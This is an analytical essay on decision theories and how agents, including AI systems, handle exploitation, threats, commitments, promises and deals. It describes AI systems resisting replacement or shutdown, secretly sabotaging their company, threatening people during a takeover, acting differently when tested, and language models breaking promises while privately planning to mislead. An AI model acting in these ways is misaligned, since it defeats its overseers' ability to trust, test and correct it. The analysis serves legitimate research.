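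The predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance. Suppose 1% of homes have termites, and she sends letters according to forecasts that are right 52% of the time, both for homeowners who would pay and for those who would refuse. A homeowner who gets the letter should then put the chance of termites at about 1.08% if she refuses and 0.92% if she pays. On a $1,000,000 loss, that is a difference of about $1,600 in expected loss, so EDT still recommends paying the $1,000. It stops recommending payment only if the predictor's accuracy is below about 51.3%.

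*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an EDT agent will pay even if she knows her own inclinations. This is right if the predictor foresees the act itself, because the act then gives the homeowner evidence even after she has noticed that she is inclined to pay. If the predictor reads only her inclination, the act gives her no further evidence once she knows that inclination, and EDT tells her to keep the money.

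In *termite dilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" because people normally use it for something else. The sender did not put the termites there and threatens nothing. She profits only from houses without termites, because only their owners pay. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives an earlier version about an AI that trades shares. A researcher with access to the AI's source code sends it a similar message about a possible scandal that would cost it $150 million, and asks for $100 million. An AI that follows EDT pays. If there was never a scandal, which is likely, it has lost the $100 million for nothing.

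### What limits the losses

Both schemes fail if the victim can avoid them cheaply. On Monday, the CDT buyer would rather skip Tuesday's sale, so he leaves if leaving is free. The seller collects her 20 cents only if he has no free way out. A surprise offer is more dangerous, because he no longer wants to leave once the boxes are in front of him. The EDT homeowner can protect herself by arranging in advance never to answer such letters.

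Learning from experience helps a CDT agent more than an EDT agent. Suppose a trading program scores each kind of purchase by what earlier purchases earned. It will find that the boxes lose 25 cents each on average and stop buying them. A seller who correctly expects no purchase has to put $3 in both boxes and risks losing $2 if the program ever buys one again, so she has good reason to stop selling. An EDT agent would learn the wrong lesson from past termite letters. Among homeowners who get the letter, everyone who pays turns out to have no termites and everyone who refuses turns out to have them, so paying seems to work. To see the mistake, a homeowner would also have to look at the houses that got no letter, and notice that people who would pay have termites as often as people who would refuse.

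In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales is not convinced by the common argument that developers and competition will remove such weaknesses from any highly capable AI system. He sets aside the dispute between EDT and CDT and studies a different weakness, found in agents whose preferences let a trader lead them through a series of deals to a certain loss, for example because they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Company boards face strong competition, yet they decide by majority vote, which can produce this kind of circle when three directors rank three plans differently.

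Bales argues that a system gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that never happens. Somebody has to know about the weakness, want to use it and be able to. An exploiter can also use fraud or threats, which work even on agents with perfectly consistent preferences. Developers could instead put the effort needed for immunity into, say, improving the system's understanding of financial markets. Bales still expects some pressure towards systems that are hard to exploit, mostly in situations they are likely to meet and where the danger is serious.

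If the same is true of decision theories, a system that met such sellers every day would probably lose the habit of buying empty boxes through training and competition. Training and competition would be less likely to remove a weakness that only a rare and well-informed opponent could exploit. Bales mentions in a footnote that some kinds of exploitation might be more likely if an opponent had the AI's source code. In the Adversarial Offer, a seller who has the code of a deterministic CDT program can predict it perfectly, so the program loses the full dollar on every purchase.

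## Threats and first-mover commitments

The sender of the termite letter made no threat, because she had no power over the termites. An ordinary blackmailer can cause the harm and offers not to if she is paid. Her target gains by paying, so both CDT and EDT can recommend it. But an agent who reasons this way may attract threats that a more stubborn agent would avoid.

### How a threat works

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and care only about their own wealth. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500. She says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

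Before making this demand, Alice has to judge how likely Bob is to pay. She gains $1,000 if he pays, and loses $500 if he refuses and she presses the button. If she is sure to carry out the threat, making it is profitable on average when his chance of paying is above one third.

She must also convince Bob that she will press the button if he refuses. This is hard because once he has refused, pressing it costs her $500 and gains her nothing. A CDT agent with no reputation to protect would not press it, and Bob could foresee this and ignore her. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a friend of its author who, as a toddler, used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. Her threat was weak because she could not bind herself to carry it out. An AI might be able to bind itself just by altering its code.

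An AI would face the same difficulty if it threatened to kill an engineer who refused to connect it to the internet, once it had taken over the world without his help. After taking over, it would have no further use for the threat, so the engineer would have less to fear from an AI that could not commit itself in advance to carrying it out.

Suppose Alice solves the problem by connecting the button to a timer that only a payment of $1,000 can stop. If Bob follows CDT, he compares losing $1,000 with losing $10,000, and pays. If a refusal leads to the damage with probability f, refusing costs him f × $10,000 on average, so he pays whenever f is above 10%, even if he is unsure that the timer works. An EDT agent pays too. She already knows that she has been threatened, so refusing cannot be evidence that she was not.

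Anyone who knows how Bob chooses can therefore be almost certain of getting the $1,000. If Alice knew that he would refuse, she would expect to lose $500 by threatening him and would leave him alone. Once the timer is running, paying is Bob's best option, but Alice started it because she expected him to pay. *The Commitment Races problem* describes agents who care only about the future consequences of their acts as both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats no matter how those threats came about.

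According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion works best when the threatener can gain a lot compared with what she risks, when the target would lose far more if the threat were carried out than he would save by refusing a bluff, and when the threat would hurt him much more than her. Alice's threat meets all three conditions. She risks $500 to gain $1,000, Bob risks an extra $9,000 to save $1,000, and pressing the button would cost him 20 times as much as it would cost her.

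### When a policy of refusal pays

Suppose Bob can choose in advance between always paying and always refusing, and his choice may affect whether Alice threatens him. Let r be the chance that she threatens him if he always refuses, and y the chance if he always pays. Let D be the demand and L the damage.

Average loss from refusing: r × f × L

Average loss from paying: y × D

Refusing is better if r / y < D / (f × L)

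If Alice always threatens payers and always carries out her threats, y and f are both 1, and refusing is better only if r is below 10%. If she carried out only half of her threats, refusing would be better if r were below 20%.

This condition is harder to meet than the one in Newcomb's problem, where EDT recommends taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Suppose Alice forecasts Bob's response, is equally accurate about payers and refusers, and threatens him whenever she expects him to pay. If her accuracy is R, then y is R and r is 1 − R, so refusing is better only if (1 − R) × $10,000 is less than R × $1,000, which requires her to be right more than about 91% of the time. The threshold is higher because Bob risks a large sum to save a small one, whereas someone who takes one box gives up a small sum for a chance at a large one.

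The table shows how the condition changes with the stakes, assuming that threateners always carry out their threats. The last column gives the confidence that the threatener herself needs. Carrying out the threat costs her $500 in the first three rows and $1,000,000 in the last.

| Demand | Damage to target | Refusing pays if refusers get threats less than this fraction as often as payers | Equivalent accuracy of her forecast | Chance of payment at which threatening breaks even |
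|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10,000 | 1% | 99% | 83% |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 10% | 91% | 33% |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | 50% | 67% | 9% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The sceptics' argument about noise is therefore much stronger for threats than for Newcomb's problem. If Alice is right 75% of the time, a refuser loses $2,500 on average and a payer loses $750, so an AI that refused on principle would do worse than one that followed CDT. If her forecasts are no better than chance, she threatens refusers and payers equally often (r = y), and the best policy is to pay whenever the expected damage exceeds the demand, which is what a CDT agent does.

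Bob can deter Alice without refusing every time. If he pays less than a third of the time, at random, threatening him loses her money on average. If he pays just under a third of the time and she threatens him by mistake, he loses about $7,000 on average instead of $10,000. But this works only if Alice knows how likely he is to pay and Bob knows how much pressing the button costs her. If it cost her only $100, she would profit from threatening anyone who paid more than about 9% of the time.

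### FDT's case for refusing

Yudkowsky and Soares use a case they call mechanical blackmail to illustrate how an FDT agent responds to threats. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it. She is a perfect predictor, and she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

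CDT and EDT agents pay when they receive the blackmail letter, so the blackmailer sends it to them. An FDT agent compares what would happen if its decision procedure returned each answer. If the procedure returned "pay", the blackmailer would foresee this and send the letter, and the agent would lose $1,000. If it returned "refuse", she would not send the letter, and the agent would lose nothing. The agent therefore refuses.

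An FDT agent does not refuse whatever the odds. Suppose the blackmailer always threatens payers but wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers. A refuser then loses $900 on average, which is still better than losing $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses even when it is holding a letter sent by mistake. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and the agent would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011% for the second case, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110.)

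The example is unusually favourable to refusers because publication hurts the blackmailer as much as it hurts the agent. If refusers and payers are equally common, she makes money only if she threatens refusers less than 0.1% as often as payers. Refusing leaves the agent better off below the same threshold, so a blackmailer who is careful about her own interests will choose her targets accurately enough to make refusal worthwhile. Alice has no such reason to be careful, because with equal numbers of payers and refusers she makes an average of $250 per target by threatening everybody. Each refuser then loses $10,000.

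Yudkowsky and Soares also note that CDT and EDT agents would both pay beforehand for a chance to bind themselves to refuse. If binding oneself is rational, they argue, it should also be rational to act as though one had done so, which needs no foresight or special device. They add that an FDT agent holding the letter would not want to switch to CDT, because it would reason that a procedure that switched would get more letters.

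Schwarz thinks refusing to pay is terrible advice to someone who has already received a threat. In his example, Stormy knows about Donald's indiscretion and is considering blackmail. If Donald refuses and exposes her as a blackmailer, they both suffer, so it is better for him to pay, and she can foresee this. The blackmailer is very reliable but not infallible, and the victim is sure he will never face a similar choice again, so refusing cannot help him later. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," Schwarz writes. He accepts that agents who refuse may have better lives overall because they receive fewer threats, but he denies that this makes refusing rational for someone who has received one.

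In response to this objection, a commenter on Schwarz's blog quoted the argument that the person holding the letter may be a version of the victim that exists only in the blackmailer's forecast, in which case refusing does prevent the blackmail. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself.

Even if a CDT agent were unsure whether he was real or simulated, CDT would not clearly tell him to refuse. Suppose the blackmailer in the mechanical case forecasts by running a conscious simulation that cannot tell whether it is real and wants the real agent to keep the money. A CDT agent who expects to pay knows that the letter will appear both in the simulation and in reality. If he thinks he is equally likely to be in either, refusing saves $1,000 if he is the simulation and costs an extra $999,000 if he is real, so he pays. A CDT agent who expects to refuse reasons that the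 real agent would never see a letter, concludes that he is the simulation, and refuses. In this version of the problem, CDT recommends whatever the agent already expects to do.

### Threateners whom refusal does not deter

Refusing to give in to threats helps only if the threatener's decision depends on the target's policy, and the threatener may be unable to tell what that policy is. An AI could be firmly disposed to refuse and still receive threats from people who know only that most systems give in. Even seeing a system's code does not guarantee that someone can predict what it will do. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, imagines two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian jumping game in which one player tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. Each robot can see the other's program. If both could predict each other in time, one would always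 match and the other would always avoid a match, which is impossible. So at least one of them must be too weak a reasoner to work out from the program what the other will do.

A threatener who cannot tell individuals apart may still respond to how common refusal is. Suppose Alice has 100 possible targets. Twenty always pay, 50 always refuse, and the remaining 30, including Bob, run the same decision procedure. If the 30 pay, half of her targets pay and she profits by threatening everyone. If the 30 refuse, only 20% pay, and she stops because she would lose an average of $200 per target. An FDT agent in Bob's position refuses because changing the procedure's output would change all 30 answers. A CDT agent considers only his own answer to a threat that has already arrived, and pays. If more than a third of the targets always paid, the FDT agent would pay too, because Alice would threaten everyone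 regardless.

Some threateners make threats whatever their victims' policies are. A criminal might release a program that locks every computer it reaches and demands a ransom, without considering who owns them. An FDT agent who knows this should pay if the expected damage exceeds the ransom and the payment works. But the agent may not know which kind of threatener it faces. Suppose that a fraction u of the people who would threaten a payer like Bob would still threaten him if his policy were to refuse. With Alice's figures, refusing is better only if u is less than 10%.

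This creates a problem for FDT, because a threatener can gain by making herself unresponsive. If Alice sets her timer without looking at Bob's policy, and Bob thinks his policy could not have influenced the timer, he pays. An FDT agent might answer that Alice set the timer only because she expected people like Bob to pay, so he should refuse even then. But Alice could reason just as stubbornly. When each side can see the other's code, *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds it as plausible that the target gives in to a committed threatener as that the threatener gives up on a committed refuser. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni similarly argues that updateless choice does not remove an agent's incentive to make its decisions depend less on the other side's, and that the two sides can end up with incompatible demands as a result.

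Finally, the threatener may want to carry out the threat. If Bob's ruin would earn Alice $200 because his shop competes with hers, she has a reason to press the button whether or not she expects him to pay, and his refusal only gives her the opportunity. Many legitimate demands are similar. A supplier who stops deliveries to a customer who doesn't pay is acting in her own interest, and her ultimatum is closer to trade than to blackmail. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes the two by whether the threatened act would leave the target worse off than some default, such as what the other party would have done anyway, though it notes that the default can be hard to identify. An AI that mistook a supplier's demand for payment for extortion, and refused to pay, would lose the supplier without deterring any threats.

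### Chicken and the advantage of moving first

A first mover can also gain an advantage without demanding anything. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each must swerve or go straight. One driver's payoffs might be:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves | 0 | −1 |
| Goes straight | 1 | −10 |

Let p be the probability that the other driver goes straight. Swerving is worth −p, and going straight is worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p, so a CDT agent swerves if p is above 10%. Now suppose the CDT agent sees the other driver pull out her steering wheel and throw it out of the window. He knows she will go straight, so he swerves and gets −1 instead of −10. She gets 1, the best result in the table, by giving up the ability to steer.

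Game theorists call this Stackelberg leadership, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader commits first, and the follower sees the commitment and makes his best response. She therefore predicts his response to each of her options and picks the option that leaves her best off. In Chicken, he would swerve if she committed to going straight and go straight if she committed to swerving, so she commits to going straight. Alice is the leader when she sets her timer before Bob has done anything. Bob would be the leader if he could show her, before she sets it, that he will never pay.

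An agent cannot get this advantage just by reasoning as if it had moved first. Gibbard points out that if both drivers do so, they crash. He compares the mistake to one that someone who adds slowly but reliably might make. She has won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect them only by choosing the correct total on a multiple-choice test. Because her answers are always correct, she can truthfully think, "If I am going to answer $130, then $130 is correct." It would be foolish to choose $130 for that reason, since her answer does not change the sum. Likewise, a driver may be sure that his opponent has foreseen what he will do, but it does not follow that she would have swerved if he had gone straight.

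In a game of Chicken, an FDT agent treats his decision as affecting his opponent's act if that act depends on an accurate model of his decision procedure. Against a CDT driver who can forecast him, he goes straight and she swerves. If he faces an exact copy of himself, he swerves, because he knows the copy will do the same and both swerving gives 0 while both going straight gives −10.

When the opponent has already thrown out her steering wheel, CDT and EDT both recommend swerving, while an FDT agent considers why she did it. Suppose she always throws out the wheel against drivers who would swerve. Against a driver who would go straight regardless, she throws it out with probability a and otherwise swerves. A policy of swerving is worth −1 to the agent, and a policy of going straight regardless is worth −10a + (1 − a). An FDT agent therefore goes straight if a is less than 2/11, or about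 18%, and swerves if a is greater.

Which side commits first depends on what each side learns, not only on when it acts. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out her steering wheel gains nothing if her opponent doesn't see it. *The Commitment Races problem* therefore treats the "first" agent as the one whose commitment the other learns about before making its own choice. This can put the better forecaster at a disadvantage. Suppose an AI can predict people perfectly but they cannot predict it. If a person binds himself to a demand, the AI will know that he means it, and will give in if it simply makes its best response. An updateless agent might decide in advance to ignore evidence of such commitments. But its opponent may have made a similar decision, and if both sides race to bind themselves, their commitments can conflict.

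### What a CDT agent can do about threats

A CDT agent can foresee these problems and take precautions against them. The most direct is to commit in advance. For example, Bob could sign a contract that makes him pay a $9,500 penalty if he ever gives in to a threat. Paying Alice would then cost him $10,500 in total, more than the $10,000 he would lose by refusing. *Factors of extortion scenarios* cites the public American policy against paying ransoms to terrorists as a similar case, since the government would lose credibility by paying.

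The contract works only if Bob thinks of it in time, Alice finds out about it, and nobody can cancel it under pressure. If it reduces the chance that Alice threatens him from 100% to 5%, it saves him $500 on average. If it only reduces the chance to 10%, it saves him nothing. Bob must also sign before Alice makes her forecast. If she has already decided to threaten him based on an old forecast, CDT gives him no reason to sign today, even if the threat has not yet arrived. An AI might bind itself more cheaply by rewriting the way it makes decisions.

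Reputation can also protect a CDT agent. Refusing Alice costs Bob $9,000 more than paying her, and each later threat that his refusal deters saves him $1,000. If he can recover his wealth between threats, he will refuse when he expects this to deter more than nine later ones. A schoolchild may refuse to hand over lunch money to a bully for the same reason, even if it means getting hurt. Reputation only helps if people who might make threats later see the refusal, and if there is no obvious last threat. If everyone knew which threat would be the last, Bob would give in to it, so refusing the one before would deter nobody, and the same reasoning would apply all the way back to the first.

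*The Commitment Races problem* gives reasons why reputation may protect AI systems less than it protects people. A threat against an AI could be so damaging that no later benefit would make up for it. An AI may also believe that no other powerful agents are around to exploit a sign of weakness. Some AI threateners may be harder to punish than human ones.

Bob could instead delegate the decision. A company might give control of its payments to a program that pays only approved invoices, so that no manager can send a ransom. Delegation deters Alice only if the delegate does not reason as Bob does when the threat arrives, Bob cannot overrule it, and Alice knows both facts. She can respond by delegating too, for example by leaving the button with an accomplice whom Bob cannot contact.

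Schwarz's remedy of giving a CDT agent some pride has a similar effect, because the agent no longer wants to pay. Bob will refuse only if not giving in to Alice is worth more than $9,000 to him, and he must be unable to hide or lose his pride when the time comes. That pride leaves him much worse off whenever someone threatens him by mistake. Giving an AI pride could also make it vindictive in disputes unrelated to blackmail.

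Retaliation changes the threatener's calculation more directly. Suppose Bob has a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to himself. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. She needs to be more than 71% sure that he will pay for the threat to be worth making, up from 33%. An executed threat now costs Bob $11,000, so refusing is better for him only if Alice threatens refusers less than about 9% as often as payers. But a CDT agent whose money is already gone would not spend another $1,000 on revenge, so Bob's counterthreat is credible only if he has committed to it or cares about his reputation.

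## Whether an AI's promises and deals can be believed

A promise can be hard to believe for the same reason as a threat. Someone who promises to pay for a service after receiving it will have nothing to gain by paying then, and the other party can foresee this. They may therefore miss a deal that would have benefited both.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot force her to pay once they arrive, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying.

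Suppose the hitchhiker cares only about her own payoff. If she follows CDT and reaches the city, she keeps the $1,000 because paying cannot change whether she was rescued. If she follows EDT, she also keeps it, because she already knows she is safe and paying would give her no evidence of a better outcome. Either agent can work this out while still in the desert, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always notices and leaves without her.

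An FDT agent pays the driver. Her decision procedure determines what she will do in the city, and when the driver questions her, her face shows whether she expects to pay. If the procedure returned "refuse", she would probably have died in the desert. An updateless agent also pays, because she compares policies from the standpoint before the driver's decision and follows the better one in the city.

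The hitchhiker's problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, since adding $1,000 to each of its outcomes gives exactly the payoffs of the boxes. Some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that death in the desert is more vivid than an empty box, and that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. A person who would give up more than $1,000 to avoid breaking a promise pays under all three theories, so the intuition that she should pay may reflect her values and be no evidence against CDT. Schwarz thinks that taking both transparent boxes is rational, and the same reasoning favours not paying the driver.

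*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an article on the website Arbital, points out that this driver, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, has an ordinary motive, which is to be paid. It adds that the problem matters even if she is only fairly good at reading faces.

### When being a payer pays

Let V be the value of rescue and c the price. Let a be the chance that the driver rescues someone who would pay, and b the chance that she rescues someone who would not.

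Average gain from paying: a × (V − c)

Average gain from not paying: b × V

Paying is better if b / a < 1 − c / V

If being rescued is worth V = $1,000,000 and the price is c = $1,000, paying is better if non-payers get rescued less than 99.9% as often as payers. If the driver is equally accurate about both types and rescues only the people she expects to pay, paying is better when her accuracy is above V / (2V − c), or about 50.03%. The margin above one half is half as large as in Newcomb's problem, where the threshold was 50.05%, because the hitchhiker pays only when rescued, whereas someone who takes one box gives up $1,000 even when the box is empty. If the driver asked for $500,000, she would have to be right about 67% of the time, and at $900,000, about 91% of the time.

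These figures assume that the driver acts on her forecast, but a selfish driver may have no reason to. Suppose the trip costs her $200 and half of all hitchhikers would pay the $1,000. Taking everyone earns her an average of $300 per passenger. Someone she judges to be a liar will still pay with probability 1 − R, so she should leave that person behind only if R is above 80%. A less accurate driver takes everyone, so the hitchhikers who pay would have got a lift anyway. An FDT hitchhiker who knew this would keep the money, unless so many others used the same procedure that the driver would stop offering lifts. If only 10% of hitchhikers would pay, the driver would take nobody without a forecast, and her forecasts would have to be about 69% accurate before she profited from taking even those who seemed honest.

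### Constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier, whom Yudkowsky and Soares list among their forerunners, defended a disposition like the payer's in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A "straightforward maximiser" does whatever is best for her at each moment. A "constrained maximiser" keeps her side of a mutually beneficial bargain if she expects the other party to do the same, even when cheating would benefit her more. Gauthier assumed that people can judge each other's dispositions better than chance but not perfectly, and he argued that a self-interested person would choose to be a constrained maximiser.

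Whether he is right depends on how well people recognise each other. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximiser trusts a straightforward one and gets cheated.

Constrained maximiser's average: r × p − (1 − r) × q

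Straightforward maximiser's average: r × q × 2

The constrained maximiser does better if p / q > 1 + 1/r

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as they get cheated. If only a tenth are, the ratio must exceed 11. The hitchhiker needs a ratio of only about 1.001, because she gives up very little compared with what she gains and nobody can cheat her.

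A CDT agent can accept Gauthier's argument about dispositions and still call the act of keeping the bargain irrational, as she can with one-boxing. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* discusses whether rational agents can be "resolute", meaning that they stick to a plan even when it conflicts with what they now prefer. If they can, they need binding devices only to make up for lapses in rationality. Otherwise they depend on such devices, and Andreou points out that a suitable one may be hard to identify or unavailable. For example, the hitchhiker in the desert has nobody to witness a contract.

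### How a CDT agent can be believed

Outside the desert scenario, CDT agents have several ways to make promises credible. For example, suppose the driver can sue, and a hitchhiker who loses in court must pay the $1,000 plus $500 in costs. She will then pay voluntarily if refusing would give her more than a two-thirds chance of losing in court. But the driver must also be willing to sue, and Arbital's driver asks for an honest promise because he does not want to bother with small claims court.

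Reputation can also support promises, as it can support a refusal to give in to threats, if the agent expects enough later business. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling another agent's decision procedure to judging her by her reputation, but the two methods can give different answers. A CDT agent can build an excellent reputation by keeping every promise that others will hear about, then break one that they won't. Someone with an accurate model of her procedure would not trust that promise.

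### Programs that read each other

An AI might also show the other party its code. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each submit a program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses for its player. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only her own program.

The economist Preston McAfee proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 0. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate in a single round. But they may also both defect, since two programs that always defect are in equilibrium too. McAfee's program is also fragile, because an extra space in one copy makes both defect.

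*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* mentions two more robust designs. The first is a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs will cooperate with each other if they search for long enough, even if their code differs. To see why, let C be the statement that both cooperate. If a proof of C existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so C would be true. The logical system in which the programs search can itself prove that if C is provable, then C is true. According to a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So a proof of C exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

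The second design is a program that usually simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response, but 5% of the time cooperates without simulating. The 5% chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other endlessly. A chain of simulations lasts for 20 runs on average and ends in cooperation, which every program in the chain then copies. An opponent that cooperates with probability p receives cooperation with probability 0.05 + 0.95p. At the usual payoffs, each player loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 when the other cooperates, so the opponent averages 2 × (0.05 + 0.95p) − p = 0.1 + 0.9p, which is highest when it always cooperates.

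DiGiovanni argues that none of this requires a non-causal decision theory. One program reads the other and responds to what it finds, which is ordinary cause and effect, so a CDT player will choose a conditional program for its effects. She defects only if her only options are plain cooperation and plain defection, and he thinks that many real dilemmas, especially between advanced AIs, will offer more than that. Similarly, a CDT agent that could install a rule to pay on arrival and show it to the driver would get its lift.

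The rule must be in place before the driver looks, so FDT seems to keep an advantage in deals that nobody foresaw, because an FDT agent can be trustworthy without preparation. DiGiovanni replies that an agent that adopted FDT earlier has in effect committed in advance, as a CDT agent could. If it adopts FDT only now, someone must explain why the other party's forecast would depend on its new procedure. This is a good reply about agents that choose their own procedures, but a developer choosing a procedure for an AI may still prefer the one that does not rely on foreseeing each deal.

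Both kinds of agent also have to prove that the code they show is the code that will run. A language model's weights are too hard to interpret to prove this, so a driver would have to test the model in a simulated city instead. But a CDT model that could tell the tests from the real trip would pay in the tests and keep the money after the real trip.

### How language models keep their word

Someone who can't inspect or run a model can still look at how models have behaved. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games with groups of three to five players. In one game, a player who volunteers gets nothing. Players who don't volunteer get $1 each if someone else does, but lose $5 each if nobody does. The researchers told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice.

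The models broke their announced promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to 68% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. When a model could gain by breaking its promise without harming the group, it did so 73% of the time, compared with 38% when its gain came at the group's expense. Most models usually did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

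These rates overstate how untrustworthy the models would be in a real deal, because the researchers wrote the promises themselves and the prompt told the model to maximise its own outcome. The rates are also weak evidence about decision theory. Nobody in these games predicted the model's choice and acted on the prediction, so even an FDT agent would often have had no reason to keep its word.

In a second experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the models write their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played the same six games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round they wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw the others' announcements and then acted. Afterwards they rated how much they trusted each other.

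How often models broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude never did so in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but it did so 62% of the time in the volunteering game. Llama's rate ranged from 10% to 98.6%. In the games where models broke their word most often, more than 90% of the broken announcements contradicted a private plan the model had written beforehand, so the model had recorded its intention to mislead. However, these plans may not reflect how the models actually reached their choices.

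Repeated play made some models more honest, as the argument from reputation predicts. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, every Claude agent broke its word in the first round, but only 6% did in the second and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. In every round, at least 90% of GPT-5.2 agents broke theirs. Llama agents also broke nearly all their announcements, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left all five players better off than the players in GPT-5.2's groups. In groups that mixed models, some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting gaps in earnings lasted for all ten rounds.

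*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tracked the promises AI models made in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiated alliances, over eight games per model. The models broke promises to support another player or join an attack more often than other kinds of promises. Across these studies, whether a model keeps its promises in one setting is poor evidence of whether it will keep them in another, so a person making a deal with an AI would want some other assurance.

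### Deals between humans and AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that current law will push people and human-level AI systems into a prisoner's dilemma. A company that owns an AI sharing 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one sharing 80%. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down. Each side does best by trying to disable the other, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual conflict.

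Salib and Goldstein do not think people and AI systems could avoid conflict by signing a peace treaty, because a contract on that scale could not be enforced. If one side broke it, nobody would be left to sue. They think a legal right not to be switched off would also fail, partly because people could not credibly promise to honour it as AI systems became more capable. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People might then supply computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each trade would be small enough for a court to enforce, and a side that attacked the other would lose all future trades.

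The value of those later trades depends on how long the AI expects to be around. Suppose each year of trade is worth 1 to it, and a successful attack is worth 10, gained once. If trade continues from one year to the next with probability s, it is worth 1 / (1 − s) in total, which exceeds 10 only if s is above 90%. An AI that expects a 50% chance of replacement each year values trade at only 2. It would rather attack, unless its goals would benefit from payments made after it was gone. CDT and FDT agents make this comparison the same way, so changing the decision theory would not solve the problem.

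In *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, Pan (2026) considers single deals that a few people at an AI company could make. For instance, a company might withdraw an AI that had been secretly working against it, then offer it future resources for pointing out its past sabotage. Pan says a deal's feasibility is roughly the product of four factors: what the AI gains, what people gain, how far people can believe the AI, and how far the AI can believe them.

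Suppose the AI's help is worth $10 million to the company if it is genuine, and giving it costs the AI the equivalent of $1 million. The AI helps first, and the company pays before it can check the help. If the AI thinks it has a 40% chance of being paid, it will ask for more than $2.5 million. If the company thinks there is a 40% chance that the help is genuine, it will offer up to $4 million, so they can agree. If both chances fall to 30%, the AI will ask for more than $3.3 million and the company will offer at most $3 million, so they can't agree on a price, even though the deal would be worth $9 million to the two sides together.

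A higher payment can make up for some distrust, but this depends on the AI's attitude to risk. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained language models to value extra money less and less as it accumulates, because such an AI would be cheaper to pay off. Under the formula they used, a 10% chance of an unlimited fortune is worth about $11, so an AI that could rebel with those odds would accept a guaranteed $11 instead. If it thought the promised payment had only a 20% chance of arriving, it would want about $69, and if it thought the chance was below 10%, no payment would be large enough. They tested the models on choices between hypothetical gambles, and the training worked much better on some models than on others.

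Pan is most optimistic about deals that both sides can complete and verify quickly. People can check some evidence of sabotage at once, but they would learn only later whether an AI kept a promise not to seize power. A company also lacks the authority to promise resources on behalf of governments or future generations. It may also be unclear which AI made a promise because, as *How to Count AIs* points out, AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge.

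| Barrier | Where it comes from | Would a different decision procedure in the AI help? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gains nothing by delivering once it has the payment | Decision procedure | Yes, if the buyer can predict the procedure |
| The buyer cannot tell which procedure the AI runs | Verification | No |
| The buyer cannot check the work until much later | Verification | Only if the buyer can predict that the AI will do it honestly |
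| No court will enforce the deal, or the humans lack authority to pay | Law | No |
| The company may retire the AI before paying it | Short lifetime, and law | No |

A company can avoid the first barrier by paying on delivery, if the AI trusts it to pay. If the company pays first, an AI that expects no further dealings is in the same position as the hitchhiker in the city. It will deliver only if it follows FDT or chooses updatelessly, and only if the company would not have paid an AI it expected to cheat.

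## How bargaining between AI systems can break down

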